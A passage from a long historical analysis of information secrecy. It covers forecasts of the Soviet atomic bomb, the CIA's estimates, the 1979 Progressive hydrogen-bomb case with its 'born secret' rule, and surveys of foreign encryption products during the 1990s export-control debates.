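The forecasters disagreed about talent, industry and uranium. Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them as able as anyone at Los Alamos. Groves had a low opinion of Soviet scientists and engineers. He agreed they could master the physics within a few years, but doubted a country in ruins could build the factories. Groves had overseen the building of the Pentagon as well as the bomb plants, and Gordin suggests that he gave too much weight to construction, his own speciality.

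Unlike most other forecasters, Groves also knew that the United States and Britain had secretly bought control of 97% of the world's known uranium, most of it in the Belgian Congo, through a body called the Combined Development Trust. This probably helps explain why people with more access to secrets tended to give longer forecasts. But hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war, because it had few uses beyond yellow pigment, so the known supply was a poor guide to how much the Soviet Union could find once it tried.

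McMahon pressed Groves on this forecast before the U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy and got him to agree that it was a guess. Groves defended it as based on what the work had required of the Americans, which he knew better than anyone. He added that the true figure might instead be forty or fifty years. People who knew some of these countries had told him that managers there would never dare make the mistakes such a project required. Groves also said he had no information that any other country was making a determined effort. According to the Wilson Center, however, Stalin had put the whole Soviet bomb project under a special committee on August 20, led by the secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria.

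Groves was right about most of the obstacles. Gordin argues that uranium shortages and the state of heavy industry slowed the Soviet builders most, and that the physicists estimated the date of the Soviet bomb more accurately, but for partly mistaken reasons. Almost nobody allowed for Stalin's willingness to starve the civilian economy, strip factories from occupied countries and drive the work by terror. Groves had heard that fear would paralyse Soviet managers, but on balance it seems to have made them work faster.

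The figures are also harder to compare than the table suggests, because few forecasters specified whether having the bomb meant knowing how to make one, running a reactor, testing a device or holding a stockpile. Gordin points out that this vagueness let people repeat "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949 without feeling they had been wrong. The forecasters' agreement on the number looked like confirmation, though they had reached it by different and sometimes contradictory arguments.

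### Sharing the secret or keeping it

These forecasts entered policy debates before anyone had tested a bomb. Bush and Conant sent Stimson a memorandum in September 1944 because they feared that President Roosevelt hoped to keep a lasting Anglo-American monopoly. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) credits this reading to the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg. Bush and Conant reasoned that if the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years, the only way to prevent an arms race was to exchange scientific information freely under an international body with the right to inspect every laboratory and plant. Groves, who expected the Soviets to take twenty years, believed the monopoly would give the United States a long-term military and diplomatic advantage. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to push ahead alone and use the monopoly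 to make the Soviet Union more manageable.

Stimson moved between these positions. In July 1945, after meeting the Soviet leaders at Potsdam, he doubted that the United States could safely share atomic secrets with a police state. By September 11 he had changed his mind, and in a memorandum to Truman he proposed approaching Moscow directly with an offer to stop work on bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. He estimated that the Soviets would need between four and twenty years to build a bomb, a range that included both Bush's and Groves's estimates. He argued that the date mattered much less than whether the Soviets were willing partners when they got the bomb. In the terms of the model, Stimson had given up on estimating *T* and wanted to reduce *V*, the harm that a Soviet bomb would do.

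The cabinet debated the proposal on September 21, Stimson's last day in office. Dean Acheson, standing in for Byrnes, and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, supported an approach to Moscow. James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, opposed it and doubted that trust would bring anything in return. Truman chose to talk to Britain and Canada first, and told reporters in October that the United States would not share its engineering know-how. Like Groves in the Smyth Report, he distinguished science that others could work out from industrial methods that he hoped they could not.

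After hearing Groves's forecast, McMahon's committee wrote the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946. The Act created a civilian commission and a new category called restricted data, which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material for power. This information was secret from the start and stayed secret unless the commission decided that publishing it would not harm national defence. The Act also prohibited exchanging information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries, even Britain, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

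It is hard to show that Groves's forecast led Congress to tighten the rules on information, since McMahon openly doubted the forecast. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which broke in February 1946, probably had more influence. An early version of the bill had a section on the dissemination of information, which the final version replaced with one on its control. Congress made this change in response to evidence that some of the secrets had already leaked.

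### The CIA's dates

The Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the new CIA in 1947, was responsible for the official forecast. Its nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the wartime project. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their forecasts from 1946 until five days before the test, and a collection of declassified documents edited by Burr (2009) adds one more forecast.

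| Date of estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1, 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 15, 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| September 20, 1949 | Not repeated here | Mid-1953 |

The analysts issued the last of these estimates three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it. The range given in 1946 began only four months after the true date, while the "most probable" date given in 1948 was almost four years late. In Steury's words, the projections became "more precise but less accurate."

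The analysts had hoped to follow Soviet work through scientific papers, but Soviet security made that impossible, and by March 1948 field officers reported that no useful science was coming out of the country. The analysts relied instead on what they thought they could measure, such as uranium reserves and industrial capacity, and based their timetable for the Soviet project on the American one. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Truman in the agency's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that it was still necessary to rely on American, British and Canadian experience.

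In the June 1947 estimate, the analysts assumed that the Soviets had at best just reached the stage of the first American reactor, which started on December 2, 1942. The first American test followed two years and seven months later, on July 16, 1945. Adding the same interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date the analysts set as the absolute lower limit for a Soviet bomb.

Steury concludes that American experience did not offer a valid timetable for the Soviet project, but the dates suggest it was a surprisingly good guide. The first Soviet reactor started on December 25, 1946. Adding the time the Americans took from first reactor to first test gives the second week of August 1949, about three weeks before the actual Soviet test. The match is partly luck and partly a result of the Soviets following the American route. Still, mirror-imaging did less damage to the estimates than the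 analysts' ignorance of the starting date and their belief that a uranium shortage would delay the whole project.

That belief was based on prewar geological surveys. The Americans controlled ore containing 50% uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. Extracting uranium from poor ore takes more labour and chemicals, but a government willing to supply them can still do it, and by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals. The analysts also assumed that Western export controls were leaving Soviet plants short of equipment. British intelligence also relied mainly on the uranium shortage, and forecast a bomb by January 1951.

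The best evidence against the uranium assumption came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer from the plant reported that it was making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, when the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium this pure is useful for extracting uranium metal, and so much of it had no other plausible use. The analysts calculated that it was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, which would use up the entire Soviet uranium supply they had estimated, about 2,700 tons, in less than four years.

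The analysts could have concluded that the Soviets had found more uranium, since nobody sets up calcium production on that scale without expecting to have the ore to match. The June 1947 estimate recognised that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but dismissed this because the known uranium reserves could not supply them. In July a source at Bitterfeld produced shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where captured German specialists were making uranium metal. Later that year the CIA tested samples and confirmed that the calcium was suitable. In December the analysts moved the earliest possible date back by a year, to 1951.

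More analysis made the forecast worse because most of it refined the same assumption. The analysts narrowed their range of dates without learning anything new about Soviet progress. By July 1948 they had accepted that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than they had thought, but they used this information selectively. They raised their estimate of the future stockpile and brought the earliest date for a bomb forward to mid-1950, while keeping mid-1953 as the most probable date. If the supply of ore limited the first bomb, they should have brought that date forward too.

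Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist who had tracked the calcium, blamed the mistaken estimates on hubris. Steury suspects that analysts with a scientific background trusted geological surveys more than informants. He also notes that the office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. Intelligence collection had gaps too. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that the agency knew the Soviets could make heavy water in quantity, but did not know that Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet scientists, had chosen graphite instead because it was quicker.

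Some of the evidence was unusable. In November 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, announced that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". The Soviets knew the design by then but had not yet built a bomb, and Moscow had an obvious reason to bluff, since a reputation for having the bomb might deter an American attack.

Proof of a Soviet bomb came after September 3, 1949, when an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and the first 111 all had natural causes. The following month Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months". The error was about ten months when measured from mid-1950, the earliest date in the CIA's estimate. McMahon read out the estimate's other date, mid-1953.

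### What the spies had already delivered

None of the forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, worked on gaseous diffusion in New York before moving to Los Alamos, and gave Soviet intelligence material from both places. Ted Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, spied independently of Fuchs. The two supplied the design of the Nagasaki bomb. The Soviets tested that design before any of their own because their designers feared execution if the first test failed.

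Fuchs had described the implosion bomb to his courier in June 1945, two months before the Smyth Report came out. The report's reviewers had taken great care to remove information that the Soviet Union already had, though their cuts still kept it from other countries and the American public. Fuchs had also been a Soviet source inside the diffusion project, which weakens Lewis Strauss's later suggestion that the Soviets had developed their diffusion process from the Smyth Report.

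Smyth slightly overstated the case in thinking that the discovery of the spies removed any doubt that publishing had been right. The spies' reports reached only a few trusted people, who had to worry that the Americans had planted them. Soviet managers could hand an official book to thousands of engineers and use it to check what the spies had sent.

Burr cites an estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. By that estimate, the test would otherwise have come between August 1950 and August 1951, and Szilard, Bethe, Seitz and the CIA's first range would all have been about right. The agency's later date of mid-1953 would still have been two or three years too late, so spying explains only part of the error. According to Steury, CIA analysts still held in July 1950, five months after British police arrested Fuchs, that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the American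 project.

### Whether the long forecasts served secrecy

People may have chosen the forecast that suited their policy. Groves wanted to keep the monopoly and gave one of the longest forecasts, while Bush and Conant wanted to share information and gave one of the shortest. Groves's estimate also rose from about ten years at a War Department meeting in September 1945 to fifteen or twenty years before the Senate in November, although the later estimate was for a country working in complete secrecy.

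The case for secrecy depends on how many years disclosure would save the Soviets. A long forecast alone does not support it, because if they would take twenty years whatever the Americans published, publishing would do little harm. Groves told the U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy that a country with open help from American, British and Swiss industry could build a bomb in five to seven years. Compared with fifteen to twenty years without help, this meant that American engineering knowledge would save a rival eight to fifteen years. The Soviets took four years with no open help. Their spies delivered less than the full assistance Groves had in mind, but the one or two years this saved suggest that he greatly exaggerated how much time secrecy could gain.

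There are good reasons to doubt that Groves's policy produced his forecast. The uranium monopoly gave him an honest reason for pessimism about Soviet prospects, but he could not mention it in public, so the senators could not question it. Oppenheimer also expected the Soviets to take a long time, though he had sat on the Tolman committee, which doubted the long-term value of secrecy. At his security hearing in 1954 he called his forecast "a bad guess". The CIA's analysts had nothing obvious to gain from predicting a late date, and their mistake helped bring about the abolition of their office in 1950.

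Gordin thinks institutional interests also influenced the armed services' forecasts. The Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, preferred forecasts of an early Soviet bomb, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, preferred later dates. But Air Force intelligence agreed with the CIA's estimate of July 1948, and six weeks before the Soviet test it issued an assessment with the same most probable date. Any bias it had toward an early date was too weak to overcome the shared assumption about uranium.

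The long forecasts were useful to people who wanted to keep the monopoly, and Groves may have been less critical of his own figure for that reason. But they weakened the case for spending money to prepare for a Soviet bomb. Strauss, who called the Smyth Report a serious breach of security, was among the officials who pressed for a system to detect foreign tests, fearing an "atomic Pearl Harbor". The system began routine operation in the spring of 1949, a few months before the first Soviet test and four years before the date the CIA had considered most probable for a Soviet bomb.

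## The hydrogen bomb article in The Progressive, 1979

Officials decided in 1945 what the Smyth Report would contain, but in early 1979 the decision to publish lay with *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin that sold about 40,000 copies. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with an economics degree, had written an article for it on how hydrogen bombs work. To stop publication, the US government had to persuade a judge that other countries did not already know what Morland had found out.

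A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off a fusion explosion that can be far larger. Five countries had one in 1979: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Morland, who had no security clearance, had pieced the article together over six months from published material, visits to weapons plants (with the Department of Energy's permission) and interviews with employees. On February 27 the magazine sent the article to the department for fact-checking. Officials replied that parts were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government sued on March 8.

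### The "born secret" rule

Under the Atomic Energy Act, weapons information is secret from the start, even if a private citizen works it out from library books. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, pointed out during the case that under this theory the government did not have to show a leak or any earlier classification. According to *Security Classification of Information*, the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor were the only American statutes that had set up a programme to restrict information.

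But to win an injunction, the government also had to show that the publisher had reason to believe the information would injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation. An article gives little advantage to a country that already knows its contents, so the two sides argued mainly about who already had the information.

### What the witnesses said about lead time

The government admitted that some of Morland's facts were public, but argued that others had never appeared in print and that nobody had published them all together. One of its witnesses was Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the American bomb. The judge's opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), quotes Bethe's view that the concepts were not in the public literature and that scientists outside government weapons programmes probably did not know them. For the defence, Theodore Postol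 of Argonne National Laboratory swore that any competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the weapon's inventors.

In May 1979, the magazine printed excerpts from the affidavits as *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Most of the government's witnesses wrote that publication would help other countries build the weapon sooner, but did not estimate how much sooner. One noted that the countries that already had the hydrogen bomb had taken two to nine years to get from a fission explosion to a thermonuclear weapon. A defence witness wrote that others would arrive at Morland's ideas "not within years, but within hours".

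Both figures could be true. The "hours" cover only the time a physicist needs to grasp the principle with the right sources at hand, while the two to nine years also include calculation, manufacturing, testing and any political hesitation. Those years are therefore an upper limit on the time an article about the principle could save. China went from its first fission test to its first hydrogen bomb test in under three years, while France took more than eight. If French physicists spent most of that time looking for the principle, publishing it could save a similar country years, but much less if they were mainly short of materials or money.

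The experts best placed to say what an outsider could deduce were not allowed to read the article. Five university physicists gave evidence for the defence without having seen it. The Justice Department denied clearances to three of them before the hearing, and the other two refused on principle to apply. Scientists with clearances could read the article, but they already knew how the bomb worked, so they could not easily judge how obvious it was to anyone else.

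### Judge Warren's reasons

Federal judge Robert Warren heard the case in Milwaukee on March 26. He decided it on affidavits, without cross-examination, and rejected a proposal to appoint a panel of experts because he thought it would only add opinions. He concluded that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in the public realm. He thought it might let a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because the bomb also takes a large industry and many skilled people.

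Warren supported this by asking, in effect, why only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test if the information was so easy to get. But a country needs a fission bomb before it can build a hydrogen bomb, and by 1979 only six countries had openly tested one. Five of those six had gone on to build a hydrogen bomb, and the sixth, India, had held its first fission test only five years earlier. The small number of countries with hydrogen bombs is therefore better evidence of how few had fission bombs than of how well the United States had kept the principle secret.

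Warren also cited G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who had worked out the power of the first atomic explosion from photographs in *Life* magazine. He took this to show that an exceptional person can extract information that others would miss, and therefore that facts can be public without being obvious. That is a fair point about ordinary readers, but a government trying to build a hydrogen bomb would put its best physicists on the problem.

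Warren settled the matter by comparing the two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". But the harm at stake was only the added danger from some country getting a hydrogen bomb earlier than it otherwise would have, and nobody had told the court how much earlier. Weighing annihilation instead means that almost any chance that a rival lacks the information justifies secrecy, and the estimates of who knew and how long the others would take hardly matter. Warren wrote in his opinion that the article "could possibly" help a country move faster, but two days later he formally found that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage".

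Warren first proposed that five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists, try to settle which passages to cut. When the magazine refused, he issued the injunction. He believed it was the first time an American court had stopped a publication in this way.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The government had already tested what physicists could work out without secret information, though the test concerned fission bombs rather than hydrogen bombs. In the early 1960s officials worried about which country would get nuclear weapons next, and called this unknown country the "Nth country". In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two that designed American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a bomb from unclassified sources. A third joined in 1965 and one of the original pair left in 1966.

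The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, describes the rules in a collection of declassified records. The physicists could use Livermore's computers and unclassified library, but had to avoid all secret material. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could reveal that they were on the right track. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took about three years and roughly three person-years of effort. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report on the experiment, told them afterwards that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

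This result is ambiguous under American classification doctrine. Three person-years is well above Quist's threshold for keeping a secret, but the Smyth Report's rules allowed release at up to five times that effort.

Three years probably overstates how long secrecy about the design would have delayed a determined government. The physicists chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and said they could have finished the other much sooner. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. The figure is too low in another way, because Livermore selected its recruits strictly and all three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Frank was asked whether any three physicists could have done it, and he suggested they could not.

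The experiment tested only the design, since the physicists had no uranium or plutonium and built nothing. They estimated in their report that plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year and several hundred staff, so the design was a small part of the cost of a weapon. The experiment is also weak evidence about hydrogen bombs. The physicists thought their fission design was credible without a test explosion, but saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing".

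The government has never published the list of unclassified works the physicists used. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) reports that the Energy Department released part of the summary in 1995 with the bibliography removed. The bibliography was still missing from the version published in 2025. Withholding it makes sense because a list of the most useful books would save a beginner much of the search, but doing so also keeps secret the best evidence of what a reader could learn from open sources.

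### Bethe and Kidder

Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist at Livermore, was the only defence witness with inside knowledge of hydrogen bombs. He thought Bethe had signed his affidavit without seeing all the evidence, and wrote to him in April 1979. Morland (2002) published their letters, three of which had been secret until 2001, in *The 1979 Bethe-Kidder Correspondence*.

Kidder based his case on civilian fusion research, which used some of the same physics as the bomb. In 1976 a Soviet scientist lectured in the United States on an idea that the US government kept classified, and officials in Washington called laboratories and asked them to keep quiet about it. *Science* reported the episode that October and linked it to hydrogen bombs. A Japanese institute then published an analysis that, in Kidder's view, showed that it fully understood the idea.

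Kidder also had a secret memo from November 1977, written by Arthur Thomas, Livermore's classification officer, to John Griffin, the Energy Department's director of classification. Thomas said that West German scientists had explained the idea to Kidder and knew it was classified. He thought the Japanese and Canadians probably had it too. He asked whether keeping it secret still brought any real advantage, and whether releasing it would change the decisions of countries without nuclear weapons. Sixteen months later Griffin was one of the two officials who ruled that Morland's article contained secret data. The law did not require Griffin to take the memo into account, because information stays restricted until the government releases it, however many foreigners know it. The magazine's editors could not have quoted the secret memo in their defence.

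Bethe called the memo relevant but compared it to "a slow leak rather than a blow-out". He accepted that West Germany and Japan might well discover the principle, but noted that both had decided against nuclear weapons. He worried about South Africa and Argentina, and somewhat less about India and Brazil. These countries had competent scientists who might not be "quite good enough to get the main idea on their own". According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication is most helpful to people in this middle range of skill. Kidder's evidence of foreign knowledge came mostly from countries that did not want the bomb, so it did not address Bethe's worry.

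Bethe also doubted that foreign weapons scientists had connected the published articles, saying that the most creative scientists do not usually read very much. Kidder replied that any country able to build a fission bomb could also assemble a few good physicists, who would certainly search the fusion literature and connect what they found. He thought the government could not claim both that the secret was as important as three cabinet secretaries had sworn and that a foreign government would look for it amateurishly. Bethe then agreed that some interested governments would probably set up a competent group, but feared that Morland's article would tempt others that had not been interested. Kidder answered that a country would still need an unpredictable number of test explosions, with serious political consequences, and that these would affect its decision more than the article would.

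Bethe and Kidder also disagreed about France. Bethe thought its long delay showed how hard the principle was to find. Kidder answered that the delay could have had other causes, and that the French had worked before the Soviet disclosure. Bethe's last, undated note said that he still disagreed about the French but that on two of Kidder's exhibits, "you are right". Morland reports that Kidder read this as conceding the whole argument. Bethe probably conceded less, because in the letter he was answering, Kidder had made only two specific points about those exhibits: that the government's own rules classified something shown in the encyclopedia's drawings, and that the *Science* article directed readers to the Soviet paper. Both points still undercut Bethe's affidavit, but the court never saw the letters.

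### The reports in the Los Alamos library

In May 1979 Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a secret weapons report from the 1950s on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake. GAO, Congress's auditor, investigated. Its *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979) explains that reviewers, some without the necessary expertise, had rushed through nearly 1.5 million documents between 1971 and 1976. One very sensitive report had been publicly available from July 1975 until May 1979. GAO's *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979) adds that about 6% of the documents in one rechecked group had been released in error.

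The magazine's lawyers asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the information was now public. He refused on June 15, holding that a mistake did not put the documents in the public domain.

Warren may have been right on the law, but the question for national security was whether a foreign government had copied the report in those four years. The library kept no record of who had read it. A foreign agent could have found it through published lists, or may never have looked. The discovery therefore proved that the information had been available, but not that any rival had it. It did weaken the case for the injunction, because the government could no longer be confident that stopping one magazine would keep the secret.

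### How the lawsuit spread the secret

Before the suit, a foreign reader of Morland's article could not be sure that an amateur had got it right. The government's public affidavits showed that he had. In April, scientists at Argonne complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn that officials had confirmed things nobody could have deduced from unclassified sources. The Energy Department classified the letter, and a student newspaper in Berkeley published it. Kidder told Bethe that the case had also shown the whole world how easy the search was, because someone with an economics degree had succeeded. Bethe agreed that the publicity gave other countries a reason to look, but asked what else the government should do. He argued that if it never sued for fear of drawing attention, anyone could publish major military secrets.

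In a June recording from MPR (1979), Minnesota's public radio network, the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had spent a week in public libraries and published a similar article. Knoll's lawyers offered it to the appeals court as evidence, but the injunction barred Knoll from saying whether it was accurate. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had held a hydrogen bomb design contest that would be won by the first person whose design the Energy Department classified. The joke relied on a weakness in the classification system, since classifying an outsider's work suggests that the work is sound.

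In August Hansen described his deductions in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on September 16. The next day the government dropped its case against *The Progressive* because an injunction could no longer keep the material secret, The Harvard Crimson reported in *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. No appeals court ruled on whether the government could suppress a private citizen's work as "born secret."

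Hansen's letter is weaker evidence for the defence than it looks. A Livermore physicist had sent him the Argonne scientists' complaint, so he could draw on what the lawsuit had confirmed. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reports that officials also suspected sympathetic scientists at the laboratories of helping the writers. Morland had toured weapons plants that, as Bethe said, would not have admitted a South African or an Argentine. These disclosures show that the government could not keep the principle secret in the United States, but not how quickly a foreign team would have found it from published sources alone.

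*The Progressive* published Morland's article in November 1979. A month later it printed his corrections, which drew on the Los Alamos report, Hansen's letter and other things he had learned during the case. Of the four countries that worried Bethe, only India has since claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb, in 1998, and outside experts dispute whether it worked as claimed. South Africa built a few fission bombs and dismantled them, and Argentina and Brazil built none. Anyone could read about the principle after 1979, so ignorance of it cannot explain why these three countries did not build hydrogen bombs.

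## Encryption exports and the surveys of foreign products, 1992 to 2000

In the 1990s, American software companies argued that foreign firms already sold strong encryption, so controls on American exports achieved nothing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications, wanted to keep the controls. Anyone could order the foreign products and take them apart, whereas the two sides in the *Progressive* case had to argue about what foreign physicists could work out. Several groups surveyed foreign products between 1993 and 1999, but a count of products could not show how good they were or who used them.

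### What the controls covered

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits (binary digits), and an attacker with no better method has to try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the work, so both sides used key length as a rough measure of strength.

Americans could make, import and use encryption of any strength at home. To export it, they generally needed a licence from the State Department, because the Munitions List, a register of military goods, covered almost anything that could keep information secret. Officials even applied this rule to software that had no encryption but let users plug in their own, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study requested by Congress. Banks and American-owned companies abroad could usually get strong products. Altman and McGlone write in *Demystifying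 U.S. Encryption Export Controls* that the State Department relied almost entirely on the NSA to decide what needed a licence.

In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, reached an agreement with the government that put mass-market software with 40-bit keys under the Commerce Department's easier rules. The committee found no analysis behind the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise. In the summer of 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with one $83,000 graphics computer, which could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days.

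The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that most American businesses used, had 56-bit keys. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys, so at the same speed the student's computer would have needed about 2,700 years to try them all. In December 1996 the government allowed companies to export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", in which a third party holds a spare key that the authorities can obtain. Two years later it dropped that condition for 56-bit products. By then DES was no longer safe either, because in July 1998 a purpose-built machine costing $210,000 had found a DES key in 56 hours (Wolfe, 1998, *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*).

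### The foreign availability test

Congress first recommended taking foreign availability into account in export licensing in the Export Administration Act of 1969, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). By the 1990s, the law required officials to consider whether buyers could get a substantially equivalent product abroad if the product was on the Commerce Department's list. The State Department, which controlled munitions, could consider this or ignore it. Exporters could challenge Commerce's licensing decisions before a judge, but not the State Department's.

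Software companies therefore had a strong reason to want encryption moved to Commerce. Three bills in Congress in 1996 would have moved it and made general availability the standard for deciding whether an export needed a licence. On November 15, 1996, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to Commerce with Executive Order 13026, but the order also suspended the foreign availability provisions of the Export Administration Act of 1979 for this encryption. Clinton determined that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. The secretary of commerce could still consider foreign products but did not have to act on what he found.

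The order can still make sense even though, in the simple model of disclosure, releasing something a rival already has does little harm. The NSA was listening to many foreigners rather than to one rival. Suppose it monitors 1,000 organisations, of which 100 care enough about secrecy to buy a separate encryption program. Foreign products protect those 100 whatever Washington does. But if American browsers and word processors come with strong encryption, the NSA may lose many of the other 900 as well. The NSA therefore needed to know whether its targets would actually use strong encryption, which the legal test did not measure because it was based on whether a buyer could get a comparable product.

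The order also stated that the government could not debate foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. It did not give the details, but part of the reason was probably that an official who said a foreign product was not comparable to an American one would be warning its users that it was weak, and perhaps that the NSA could read their messages, while calling it comparable would amount to recommending it. This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but secrecy also left the estimate to the agencies that wanted the controls, and nobody outside them could check it.

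Members of Congress tried to restore the test. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes a Senate bill of the 1997–98 Congress that would have set up a board to determine whether comparable foreign products were on sale. A House bill would have had the government's standards agency develop tests of the strength of foreign encryption, but the House passed the bill without that section. Neither bill became law.

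### Four studies of foreign products

In May 1993, the Software Publishers Association commissioned the first survey from Trusted Information Systems (TIS), a computer security company. TIS's president, a former NSA employee, testified about the results to a Senate subcommittee (Walker, 1994). In late 1994, the White House ordered a study from the Commerce Department and the NSA in response to the industry's complaints, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *PRD/NSC 48*. They finished it in July 1995 and released a censored version in January 1996. The National Research Council published its report that May. At George Washington University, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated the TIS survey in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*.

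| Study | Who paid | How it counted | Quality check | Foreign products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and TIS, 1993 to 1997 | Software Publishers Association commissioned it | Product literature and some purchases | Limited examination of several products | 340 in 22 countries by May 1994; 656 in 29 by December 1997 |
| Commerce and NSA, 1995 | US government | Purchases, plus inquiries in 31 countries | NSA evaluated 28 products, but the analysis is secret | 28 examined, from 22 producers in 10 countries |
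| National Research Council, 1996 | Study made for Congress | No count of its own | Committee read brochures and manuals | Cited the TIS survey |
| Hoffman and colleagues, 1999 | Partly Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed lobby group | TIS database, web searches and appeals on mailing lists | General judgement, with no test results | 805 in 35 countries, at least 167 of them "strong" |

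These studies were not independent. Hoffman and colleagues started from the TIS database, the National Research Council's committee read brochures that TIS had collected, and the NSA used the TIS list to help find products to buy. At one stage, TIS had brochures for all of the more than 800 American and foreign products on its list, but physical copies of fewer than 10%.

The later totals also mix new products with old ones that nobody had noticed before. Hoffman and colleagues added 149 foreign products to the 1997 total in about three weeks, mostly by searching the web. Mexico's count rose from one to six because they found one company with five products. They expected to find many more with more time, so 805 is probably an undercount of the foreign products that existed. The total still overstates the foreign competition relevant to the remaining controls, because American companies could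 already export 56-bit products by June 1999. The survey found at least 167 foreign products with longer keys, about a fifth of the total.

### Whether the foreign products were any good

Walker told the senators that TIS had ordered DES programs from several countries and that they were all "first-rate implementations". TIS had found some shortcuts, such as making keys from words the user typed in. Walker considered this adequate for business, though not for national secrets, and said American commercial products had the same shortcuts.

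The National Research Council's committee was more critical, although it had only sales literature to go on. One British product accepted one-character keys, though its manual recommended at least six characters, and it did not distinguish capital letters from small ones. With 26 letters and ten digits, there are about 2.2 billion six-character keys, roughly one five-hundredth of the number of 40-bit keys. A customer who followed the recommended minimum could therefore have less protection than the weakened American export version offered. An Israeli product allowed users to set a minimum key length of zero. The committee pointed out that manufacturers were unlikely to advertise their worst mistakes, so tests of the software would probably have found more.

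But the committee had no reason to think that similar American products were better. It cited a magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography who had opened the "protected" files of four of eight popular American programs in less than two hours. So foreigners would not necessarily have gained anything better from American exports, despite the weaknesses the committee found in foreign products. Those weaknesses did show that a "DES" label was poor evidence of possession in the strict sense, which requires a product that works.

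The NSA probably had the best evidence on quality. It evaluated 28 foreign programs, and its experts knew of attacks that outsiders had not yet discovered. Its analysis is blacked out in the public version. Banisar (1996), in *EPIC*, circulated the executive summary and reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, was suing for the full text. According to the summary, 21 of the products "purportedly" used DES and the rest used the makers' own methods. The Commerce Department's press release added only that some were less secure than advertised, without giving the number or how far they fell short. Wolfe complained that critics could not rebut an analysis they could not read.

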